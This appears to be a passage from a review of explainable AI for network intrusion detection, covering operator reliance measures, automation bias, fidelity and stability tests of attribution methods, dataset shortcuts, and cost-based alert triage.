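Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. For an IDS, this can mean very little trust. On the network described earlier, where 9% of alerts are real, a well-calibrated operator assumes that any given alert is probably false. But calibration isn't enough for appropriate reliance, which also requires accepting real alerts and rejecting false ones. An operator who knew the 9% figure and accepted 9% of alerts at random would catch only about 9 of the 99 attacks.

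Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, both give their IDS 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. One night it raises two alerts. The first correctly reports a camera that is scanning for other machines. The second is a false alarm about a thermostat that is contacting unfamiliar servers because its manufacturer has moved them. Ana dismisses the camera alert and quarantines the thermostat, while Ben quarantines the camera and dismisses the thermostat alert. They gave the same trust score and each followed the IDS once, but Ben was right both times and Ana was wrong both times.

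### Measuring reliance

A trust questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system". The answers predict behaviour only moderately well. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and intention correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who follow advice often may also follow it when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) concludes that higher trust did not necessarily lead to appropriate reliance, and that trust and a sense of understanding partly explained why people with explanations over-relied on the AI more.

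Researchers therefore also measure decisions. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first judged a case alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which participants changed their first decision after seeing the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

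Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

For each case i, CAᵢ is 1 if the person's first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if, in such a case, the person switched to the right answer. IAᵢ is 1 if the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if, in such a case, the person kept the right answer. Each variable is otherwise 0. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that the person accepted. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice, given after a right first judgement, that the person rejected.

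Suppose Ana and Ben now each judge 40 traffic records, some hostile and some harmless, before seeing the verdict of the IDS.

| Before seeing the verdict | Cases | Ana ends up agreeing with the IDS | Ben ends up agreeing with the IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right, IDS right | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Operator wrong, IDS right | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Operator right, IDS wrong | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Operator wrong, IDS wrong | 3 | 3 | 3 |
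| Total | 40 | 33 | 33 |

Ana switched to the IDS's answer in 5 of the 10 cases where she was wrong and it was right, so her RAIR is 0.50. She kept her own answer in 2 of the 7 cases where she was right and it was wrong, so her RSR is 0.29. Ben's RAIR is 0.90 and his RSR is 0.86. Yet both switched 10 times and ended up agreeing with the IDS in 33 of 40 cases. Ben finished with 35 right answers and Ana with 27, which is as many as she had before seeing any advice and three fewer than the IDS got alone.

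Agreement with the IDS is a misleading measure of correct reliance here. In 23 of the 33 cases of agreement, the operators had reached the same verdict before they saw the IDS's, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. In the other ten, the operators switched to the IDS's verdict, sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly.

RAIR and RSR have weaknesses too. They can be based on very few cases. If Ana had kept her correct answer in one more case, her RSR would have risen from 0.29 to 0.43. They also leave out the three cases where operator and IDS were both wrong, which an older convention counts as over-reliance. Because they are shares, they don't show how common each kind of case is. Suppose an operator's first guess about every alert is that it is harmless, and an explanation raises RAIR by 0.10 and lowers RSR by 0.10. This is a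 poor trade where false alerts outnumber real ones ten to one, because the operator wrongly accepts ten more false alerts for each additional real one recognized.

The bigger difficulty for intrusion detection is that both measures need an initial judgement, which triage doesn't normally include because analysts look at traffic only after the IDS has flagged it. Researchers can get round this in a laboratory by also showing participants unflagged traffic, but that makes the task rather different from triage.

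### Four accounts of what an explanation does

Suppose the false thermostat alert from earlier came with a SHAP chart showing a long bar for new destinations. Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of how the chart would affect the operator, and they differ mostly over what happens when the detector's verdict is wrong.

Designers usually hope that administrators will use the explanation as evidence of whether an alert is correct. For example, an administrator sees that the score depends on new destinations, finds that the addresses belong to the manufacturer, and dismisses the alert. If administrators use explanations this way, explanations should raise RSR without lowering RAIR. However, SHAP values describe the classifier, so they account for the score just as fully when the alert is false as when it is true. In this example, the administrator can recognize the mistake from the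 chart only by knowing or checking who owns the addresses.

Alternatively, the system may seem competent simply because it gives reasons, so the administrator quarantines the thermostat almost regardless of what the chart shows. If so, explanations should raise RAIR and lower RSR. They should also raise trust scores, so a designer who used only a questionnaire would count them as a success.

A third account, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), is that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If an explanation named the owner of each new address, the administrator could reject the thermostat alert at a glance. If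 it gave a rescaled value of 0.89, the administrator would have to return to the log and do the same work as before, so RSR should not change. Raees and Papangelis add that people put more effort into checking when a mistake would have more serious consequences for them.

Finally, an explanation adds to what an analyst must read. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that overloaded users tend either to accept whatever the system recommends or to avoid using it, and that nobody knows why users differ. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute uncritical acceptance to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their finding that people under heavy load are especially likely to skip their own check. On this account, an explanation would slow down an analyst who has two minutes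 for the thermostat alert without improving the decision. Whether the analyst wrongly quarantined the device or rightly closed the alert would depend on habit.

All four accounts could be true of the same analyst at different hours of a shift. To distinguish them, an experiment has to report how often people accept right and wrong verdicts separately, because the evidence account and the competence account both predict that people will accept more of the right ones.

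### What experiments outside security have found

The best summary of how explanations affect decisions is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the advice. Compared with people who had the advice alone, they did better by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people with advice alone, where 50% would mean no difference.

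Even that may overstate the benefit, because the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. Haag measured accuracy, so in these figures better acceptance of right advice could be partly offset by worse rejection of wrong advice.

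Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, are more favourable to explanations. They used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on work with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger where the AI gave explanations. However, the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show that explanations caused the larger gain. Haag's comparison within studies is the better guide to the effect of adding an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, like Ana, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

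In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their results and would account for less than 4% of the variation in trust. The usual argument for explainable intrusion detection therefore rests on a fairly small effect, and whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question.

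Experiments that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately mostly go against the evidence account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that combined several kinds of data advised participants. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. But explanations did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The confidence interval allows a rate with explanations of anywhere from about 32% to about 44%. Appropriate reliance rose because participants accepted right advice more often, and the paper cautions against reading this as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

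The older *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows this trade-off more clearly. It compared feature attributions with explanations that show similar past cases. Showing similar cases raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% relative to attributions, and lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% relative to no explanation. The competence account predicts this pattern, but the intervals are very wide.

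Explanations from language models seem to work similarly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies or when the answer cited sources. So people can use an explanation to judge an answer if the mistake shows in the text. But a fluent explanation of a false intrusion alert may contain no visible inconsistency, and an explanation computed from the classifier will normally be consistent with the classifier's verdict even when that verdict is wrong.

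None of these experiments involved intrusion alerts, and 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers. About a third simulated the AI. The results probably apply best to someone who set up a home router and gets an alert by phone. It is much less certain that they apply to a SOC analyst.

### Automation bias and expertise

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Explanations can at best help with errors of commission, because when the IDS misses an intrusion there is no alert to explain. Operators who have come to trust the IDS more may also check less for intrusions themselves.

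The older evidence comes largely from medicine. A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Ziadeh and Knoche report that many studies found automation bias while others found little or none, and that studies disagree on whether experts in the field show it. Expertise may reduce the bias, since experts can often judge a case from the raw data and have less need of the system's reasons for a particular recommendation.

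Kahn and colleagues' own experiment offers some support for this. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to bias and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The cadets were volunteers from one introductory course and the scenario was hypothetical, so the study can't establish that training caused these differences.

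If expertise does protect people from automation bias, the inexperienced tier 1 analysts who make most of the decisions would benefit least. But alert queues differ from the conditions in which automation bias is strongest. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An IDS with only 9% real alerts is far from constantly accurate, and its operators may be more inclined to ignore it. Excessive acceptance could become the larger problem if vendors remove most of the false alarms.

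Language models can show a comparable bias. Liu and Gao gave them C and C++ functions to check for vulnerabilities, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them fabricated. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary check lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The study did not test people or network traffic, but its results suggest caution where a language model triages alerts for a SOC, particularly with notes saying that an alert is safe to close.

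### When the explanation itself is wrong

An alert can be right while its explanation is wrong. A language model might correctly confirm that a camera is part of an attack but base its conclusion on a 71-minute connection that never took place, as in the recording error described earlier. The operator still takes the right action, so the wrong explanation may seem to do little harm.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested the effect of incorrect explanations on 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Participants got no help, advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations beside correct advice made people perform worse during the task. They also performed worse afterwards, when they classified buildings without the AI, because they had picked up faulty rules. An analyst who reads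 dozens of explanations a day presumably learns from them too, and could apply a false idea of what a scan looks like to cases the IDS never flagged.

In a second experiment, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025, *Imperfections of XAI*) had 136 people with different levels of expertise identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation. Wrong explanations affected both reliance and the accuracy of the person and AI together. They defined a wrong explanation as one that doesn't fit the predicted class, such as a description of the wrong species. In intrusion detection, an attribution that misrepresents the classifier would be harder to notice, because the measurements it names might all be plausible signs of an attack.

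*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can scrutinize its reasoning less. An analyst would therefore be least likely to question a bad explanation when the alert is genuine.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

If explanations do not reliably make people check an AI's advice, an interface can try to make them check it by using a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. The interface may require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation, make them wait for it, or ask them why it might be wrong.

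Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance, whereas feature attributions and examples had no effect in the studies they tabulated. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forms of forcing reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment in which interventions reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Forcing can make people reject more advice, whether good or bad, which raises RSR and lowers RAIR. The versions of forcing that reduced over-reliance most were often those that users found frustrating or cumbersome.

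In triage, analysts know from the alert itself that the system has flagged the traffic, so they cannot make an independent first judgement unless the designer mixes unflagged traffic into the queue. A milder version would show the analyst the device and its recent connections, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the score, attack label and explanation. If this took 30 seconds per alert, a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day would need another 37.5 hours of work daily. It would be more practical to require the step only before actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as disconnecting a bedside monitor.

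## Tests of explanations without human participants

Few of the researchers who say that explanations build trust have tested the claim with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI in all fields. Only 253 mentioned user experiments, user feedback or something similar, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included an evaluation with people. A keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

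Intrusion detection papers that test explanations without human participants include the IoT study by Wang and colleagues and the cloud study by Banu and Sangeetha. In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) write that analysts can put more trust in a method that gives the same explanation every time, but they use a program to compute all six of their quality measures. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues propose that explanations boost trust in a system that sorts alerts. The analysts they worked with named five measurements that matter to them but did not use the explanations to make any decisions.

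*Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay's study of IoT detectors, is more careful in its claims. Tolay writes that no people took part and that the results do not establish that analysts' trust or decisions improved. The "utility" in the subtitle mostly refers to reduced computation.

These researchers test the explanation itself. This is useful because an operator is unlikely to benefit from a chart that misdescribes the classifier, but even an accurate chart may not change the operator's decisions.

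### How a program grades an explanation

The usual test of fidelity deletes the measurements that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. In the camera example, SHAP credited the request rate with 0.50 and the new destinations with 0.30. Replacing the request rate with a typical value lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, a fall of 0.60. Replacing only the new destinations lowers it by 0.40, and replacing both lowers it by 0.80. The measurement with the larger share also causes the larger fall, so the ranking passes.

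Real classifiers use dozens of measurements, so the program deletes many random groups of them. It then correlates each group's total share with the fall in score. For the three deletions above, the shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80, the falls are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80, and the correlation is 0.99. A correlation near 0 would mean the shares were barely related to the classifier's behaviour.

To test stability, the program explains the same flow twice, or explains a flow and a slightly changed copy (905 requests a minute instead of 900), then compares the two explanations. A common score divides the number of measurements that appear in both top-five lists by the number that appear in either. If four of the five match, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

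Sparsity describes how few measurements an explanation relies on. Arreche and Abdallah count the importance scores that are close to zero. If eight out of ten are negligible, an analyst has only two measurements to look into. Kalakoti and colleagues use entropy, which is lower when importance is concentrated in fewer measurements.

Kalakoti and colleagues applied such tests to real alerts, which is unusual. Suricata, a widely used signature-based IDS, generated the alerts at Tallinn University of Technology's SOC over 60 days in early 2022. A neural network sorted them with more than 99% accuracy on a balanced sample. The researchers explained 2,000 of its decisions using LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two trace how the network's output changes between a neutral reference input and the actual one.

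| Method | Fidelity (correlation) | Largest change between similar alerts | Entropy | Analysts' five measurements found in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 1.7 |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except entropy. Integrated Gradients gave the most concentrated but least faithful explanations, so a short explanation is not necessarily accurate. None of the methods gave very short explanations, and the results would be a lot to read in two minutes. If the entropies use natural logarithms, DeepLIFT spread credit about as widely as an even split among ten measurements, and LIME about as widely as an even split among 21.

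Only the last column involves analysts. On average, SHAP's top five contained fewer than half of the measurements that the analysts had named, though Kalakoti and colleagues call the agreement strong and treat it as validation. A second measure, the share of the total credit that falls on those five measurements, averages 0.78 for DeepLIFT with a standard deviation of 25, which is too large for a proportion. Presumably positive and negative credits sometimes almost cancel, so the share is calculated by dividing by a total near zero, and the average then means very little.

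### What to put in place of a deleted measurement

The result of a deletion test depends on the value that replaces each deleted measurement. As with counterfactuals, the altered record can break rules that real traffic obeys, for example by showing TCP flags on a flow that does not use TCP. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) show why this matters. Two detectors can give the same output for every record that obeys the rules, so that no operator could tell them apart, but respond differently to impossible records. An explanation method that feeds them such records may then explain the same alert in two different ways. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the method uses only records that obey the rules. The same reasoning applies to fidelity tests, which also feed altered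 records to the classifier.

They then built versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that take account of the rules, though some don't guarantee that every query is valid. They compared these with the standard versions on four datasets of recorded attacks. On neural networks, SHAP's average fidelity barely changed, from 0.63 with the standard version to 0.62 with the new one. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43, below DeepLIFT, which rose from 0.51 to 0.54. LIME fell from 0.28 to −0.07. Across all the classifiers they tested, LIME's fidelity changed sign in five of 12 comparisons.

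Respecting the rules may not make LIME worse. The fidelity test replaced top-ranked measurements with their averages, which can itself create impossible records, so the test may have caused the poor result. The ranking also conflicts with that of Kalakoti and colleagues, who found SHAP well behind DeepLIFT, though the two studies used different data, networks and formulas. A designer will probably have to test the methods on a particular detector to find out which is most faithful for it.

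Arreche and Abdallah use another version of the deletion test. They remove the top-ranked measurements from the data, retrain the classifier, and treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the explanation was good. Tolay's results show how this test can mislead. One of Tolay's detectors was built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. According to its own importance scores, it relied heavily on a measurement called Number. Tolay retrained it without Number, and its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell only from 0.985597 to 0.985574. The retrained detector evidently used some of the other 38 measurements instead. Under the retraining test, Number's high rank would count as a mistake, even if the original detector did rely on it.

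### Stability and its limits

In six of the 12 comparisons that El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran, LIME gave identical lists of top features each time it explained the same flow. With the rule-respecting version, the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575, so the perfect scores had depended on how LIME generates its altered copies. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 1.0 in both versions because El-Mahmoud and colleagues had set them up to make no random choices, which means they would also repeat any errors exactly.

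Small changes to the traffic are a harder test. Tolay took 100 flows from the CICIoT2023 collection of IoT attacks and made up to five copies of each, slightly altering only continuous measurements such as rates and packet sizes. Tolay kept a copy only if the detector gave the same verdict and its confidence changed by no more than 0.05, so the explanations should have changed little. The average overlap of the top-five lists was 0.89 for a random forest (a detector that averages many large trees), 0.87 for a single decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In the typical XGBoost comparison, another measurement replaced one of the top five.

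For all three detectors, the sizes of the SHAP values shifted more for attacks than for harmless traffic. With the single tree, the shift was 28% of the total for attacks and 5% for harmless flows. This difference matters because attacks are the cases an analyst most needs to get right. However, the top-five lists did not show the same gap for every detector.

Arreche and Abdallah suggest that stable explanations deserve more trust, which is plausible up to a point. An analyst who reopened the camera alert and found different reasons for it would be right to be suspicious. But a program that gave the request rate as the reason for every alert on the network would also be stable, and its explanations would be useless.

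### Rankings that contradict each other

One might expect two methods that correctly describe the same classifier to pick out roughly the same measurements. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested set-ups that each combined a classifier with an explanation method, comparing 66 pairs of set-ups on each of their four data sets. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.26 to 0.31. The top-five lists typically shared about two measurements.

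Some of this disagreement is legitimate because many of the pairs involve different classifiers, which may use different measurements. But El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP on the same neural network and found a correlation of −0.14. The two methods had a slight tendency to rank the measurements in opposite order.

*Extending XReason* (2025) applied a stricter test, comparing SHAP and LIME with XReason, which uses logical proof instead of sampling to find a minimal set of measurements responsible for a verdict. On detectors trained with CICIDS2017, SHAP's rankings had an average correlation of 0.14 with the proven sets, and LIME's had 0.18. Individual LIME results ranged from −0.70 to 0.72. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods. A proven set has only two ranks, in or out, so a list with forty ranks cannot match it perfectly. One verdict may also have several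 minimal sets, and a method gets no credit for finding a different one.

By contrast, *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a study of a system that scores user sessions on Amazon's cloud, reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential measurements in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. This figure is hard to interpret. The 500 decisions came from an isolation forest, a kind of anomaly detector, but according to the same passage, SHAP's program for trees is incompatible with that detector. The SHAP rankings may therefore describe some other model. The disagreements are easier to understand, because they occurred mostly where two measurements had nearly equal SHAP values and a tiny change could swap their order.

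Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, looked for sources of the conflict in how people train detectors. One of their two data sets contains 674,463 flows, of which only 4,016 are harmless. They trained decision trees on it with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and ranked the measurements in three ways. Each of the six resulting rankings had a different measurement at the top. With a neural network, they either doubled the number of flows it processed at a time during training or switched to another standard training algorithm. Accuracy and other standard performance scores changed by no more than 0.1%, but SHAP's list of top measurements changed each time.

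Correlated measurements are one cause. In this data set, 30 of the 77 measurements had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another one. Suppose the office gateway records both requests per minute and packets per minute for the camera, and the two nearly always rise together. One training run may produce a detector that uses requests, and the next an equally accurate one that uses packets. Correlation can also make some explanation methods misleading. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one measurement among the flows and checks how much accuracy drops. If the detector can use the other measurement instead, both will seem unimportant. When Subasi and colleagues removed the strongly correlated measurements, the set of top measurements changed again.

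They also checked whether top-ranked measurements were useful outside the set-up that produced them. They took the top three from one classifier or method, trained a new decision tree on only those three, and called the set transferable if the tree scored at least 0.95 on a measure that accounts for the rarer class. Four of 11 sets passed on the first data set, and only one of five passed on the other, which was recorded on a 5G test network.

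Subasi and colleagues conclude that rankings of measurements have "no tangible practical value for cybersecurity experts", which goes further than their evidence. If two equally accurate detectors use different measurements, faithful explanations of them should differ, and the instability then comes from the training. Three measurements may also be too few for a good detector, even if the ranking is correct. Still, the instability could mislead an administrator. If a company retrains its detector every week, the administrator could see the camera's requests listed as suspicious one Monday and its packets the next, and might reasonably think that the camera's behaviour had changed when only the detector had.

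### Time and memory

Tolay measured how long TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for trees, took to explain 5,000 flows on an ordinary computer. It took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, 5.6 seconds for the single tree and 701 seconds for the random forest. The three detectors were almost equally accurate, but the random forest, by far the slowest to explain, raised the fewest false alarms.

This matters more if the system explains every flow rather than only alerts. With the random forest, a SOC that gets 4,500 alerts a day could explain them all in about ten and a half minutes. On a network with a million flows a day, explaining each day's flows would take 39 hours with the random forest, too long for one such machine to keep up, and five minutes with XGBoost. A gateway would be slower, but Tolay did not test one.

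Explanation methods for neural networks vary as widely in speed. In the tests by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the rule-respecting version of DeepLIFT took 7 milliseconds per explanation, Integrated Gradients 55, SHAP between 250 and 2,000, and LIME about 1,700. Even the slowest of these is short compared with an analyst's two minutes per alert. On a Raspberry Pi, however, Awasthi and colleagues measured delays of over a minute, more than half of that time.

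There is less evidence on memory use. Tolay's saved random forest detector took up 22.5 megabytes, the XGBoost detector 0.9 and the single tree 0.5. For the explanations, Tolay recorded memory use only before and after each run, which can miss the peak, so the measurements don't show whether a small gateway would run out of memory.

Explaining only the flows that the detector flags saves time, but leaves the attacks it misses unexplained. Tolay also tried explaining every flow above a much lower score, chosen to include about 95% of the missed attacks. For XGBoost, this saved 23% of the work of explaining every flow, on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. But the published shares imply that about 53% of harmless flows would also exceed the lower score. On the network with a million flows a day, the system would produce some 530,000 explanations of harmless traffic,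 mixed in with those of the missed attacks. Nobody could read them all, so "coverage" here means only that a program computed an explanation.

### Finding a shortcut in the data

The best technical argument for explanations is that they can expose a detector that has learned a shortcut, a pattern that separates attacks from harmless traffic only because of how the recording was made. Such a detector gets excellent test scores, because the test data come from the same recording, but fails on a real network.

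Subasi and colleagues seem to have printed an example without commenting on it. Their decision trees reached 99.96% accuracy on the 5G data. The tree they show first splits the flows by whether a measurement called Seq is at most 67,411. Of the 214,780 training flows above that value, 99.7% were harmless. The tree then splits the remaining flows by sTtl, the "time to live" of the sender's packets. Based on the counts in the tree, these two splits alone classify about 97.5% of the training flows correctly.

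Seq is probably the running number that the recording program assigned to each flow. If so, it shows roughly when a flow occurred, and a high number indicated harmless traffic only because of when the researchers ran their attacks. The sender's operating system sets the initial time to live, and each router lowers it by one, so on a test network it may simply identify the attacking machines. Neither feature would help detect attacks on another network.

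The accuracy score does not reveal the reliance on Seq, but almost any explanation would. SHAP, permutation importance and the tree's own scores all ranked Seq first, and SHAP also ranked it first for the neural network. Someone who knew what the column meant could have quickly deleted it. This is a slight problem for the stability and agreement tests, because Seq would have scored very well on both. It was the most consistent result in the study across different methods, detectors and random seeds.

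Tolay did investigate a less clear case. Number, the measurement that XGBoost ranked so high, had a median of 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. Such round medians suggest that the makers of CICIoT2023 grouped packets into tens for some kinds of traffic and hundreds for others, so group size could reveal which traffic was an attack. Tolay says that the figures neither prove nor disprove this leak. Retraining without Number made almost no difference, but that does not rule out the leak, because totals and counts calculated over the same groups of packets would carry the same trace and the detector could use those instead.

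Attribution charts also cannot reveal every flaw of this kind. Tolay compared rows in CICIoT2023, without using an explanation method, and found that 55% of the valid rows were exact copies of other rows. If a researcher splits such data at random, many test flows will also be in the training set, and the detector can score well by memorizing them. The SHAP values for those flows could still look sensible.

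In these cases the explanation helps the developer, who can fix the data before anyone uses the detector. For an operator, a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Suppose the office installed the detector that relies on Seq, the record number, and it flagged the camera. A faithful explanation would list the record number first. The administrator should then trust the detector less, even though this alert is correct, because a record number has no bearing on whether a camera is scanning. A less faithful method might list the request rate and the new destinations instead. The administrator would find that convincing and keep trusting a detector that will call nearly everything harmless once the record number passes 67,411.

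A designer who judged the two explanations by a trust questionnaire would pick the misleading one. The comparison with analysts' preferred measurements in the study by Kalakoti and colleagues has the same weakness, because an explanation can score well by naming sensible measurements even if the classifier didn't use them. People can also manipulate explanations to make a detector appear to rely on something it does not.

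### Rules that stand in for analysts

Some researchers go a step further and simulate the analyst's decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, start from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C_FN the cost of closing a real one (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of escalating a false one (a false positive). Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

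p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (9.1%) chance of being an attack, even if it is probably false.

On the example network from earlier, where 9.0% of alerts are real, closing every alert would miss 99 attacks at a cost of 990, and escalating every alert would cost about 1,000. Because these costs are nearly equal, an analyst who knew only the overall rate would have no good reason to prefer either option, and any information that separates real alerts from false ones would be useful.

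The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of alerts with a score of 0.2 are attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore corrected the scores of two detectors, a logistic regression and a random forest. They compared three displays on UNSW-NB15, a collection of recorded network traffic from neither a cloud nor an IoT network. The first display shows only the verdict, the second the uncorrected score, and the third the corrected score with a recommendation based on the threshold. A fixed rule replaced the analyst for each display.

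| Detector | Assumed rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Uncorrected score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Uncorrected score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Corrected score of at least 0.091 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Uncorrected score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
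| Random forest | Uncorrected score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Corrected score of at least 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that a display in line with the costs greatly reduces missed attacks, and that showing raw confidence increases them. But their simulation didn't test how the displays affect analysts, because every decision followed rules that Chowdhury and Tanvir chose. They assumed that an analyst who sees raw confidence waits for 0.7 before escalating. Had they assumed a threshold of 0.3, the simulated analysts would have missed fewer attacks with raw confidence than with the display in line with the costs. They also assumed that analysts who see the recommendation always follow it, which an experiment on reliance would have to test.

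The third rule was also bound to look good, because Chowdhury and Tanvir scored the rules with the same costs they had used to derive the threshold. If the corrected scores are accurate, no other threshold can have a lower expected cost. They varied the cost of a miss from five to 20 times that of a false alarm, but this cannot test the assumption because the threshold moves with the costs. Their safety rule escalates alerts with an uncertain corrected score, between 0.45 and 0.55, but it has no effect because the threshold of 0.091 has already escalated all of them.

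The third rule reduced both the number of mistakes and their total cost. This shows that the detectors' uncorrected scores were not accurate probabilities, because a threshold of 0.5 would then have given the fewest mistakes. Correcting the scores therefore mattered, although the simulation does not separate that benefit from the benefit of a lower threshold. The claim about raw confidence holds for only one detector. With the random forest, the stricter rule added 109 misses but slightly lowered the total cost.

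None of the three displays included an explanation. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat SHAP and LIME as extra context and warn that readable reasons do not guarantee appropriate trust. They have planned an experiment in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three displays.

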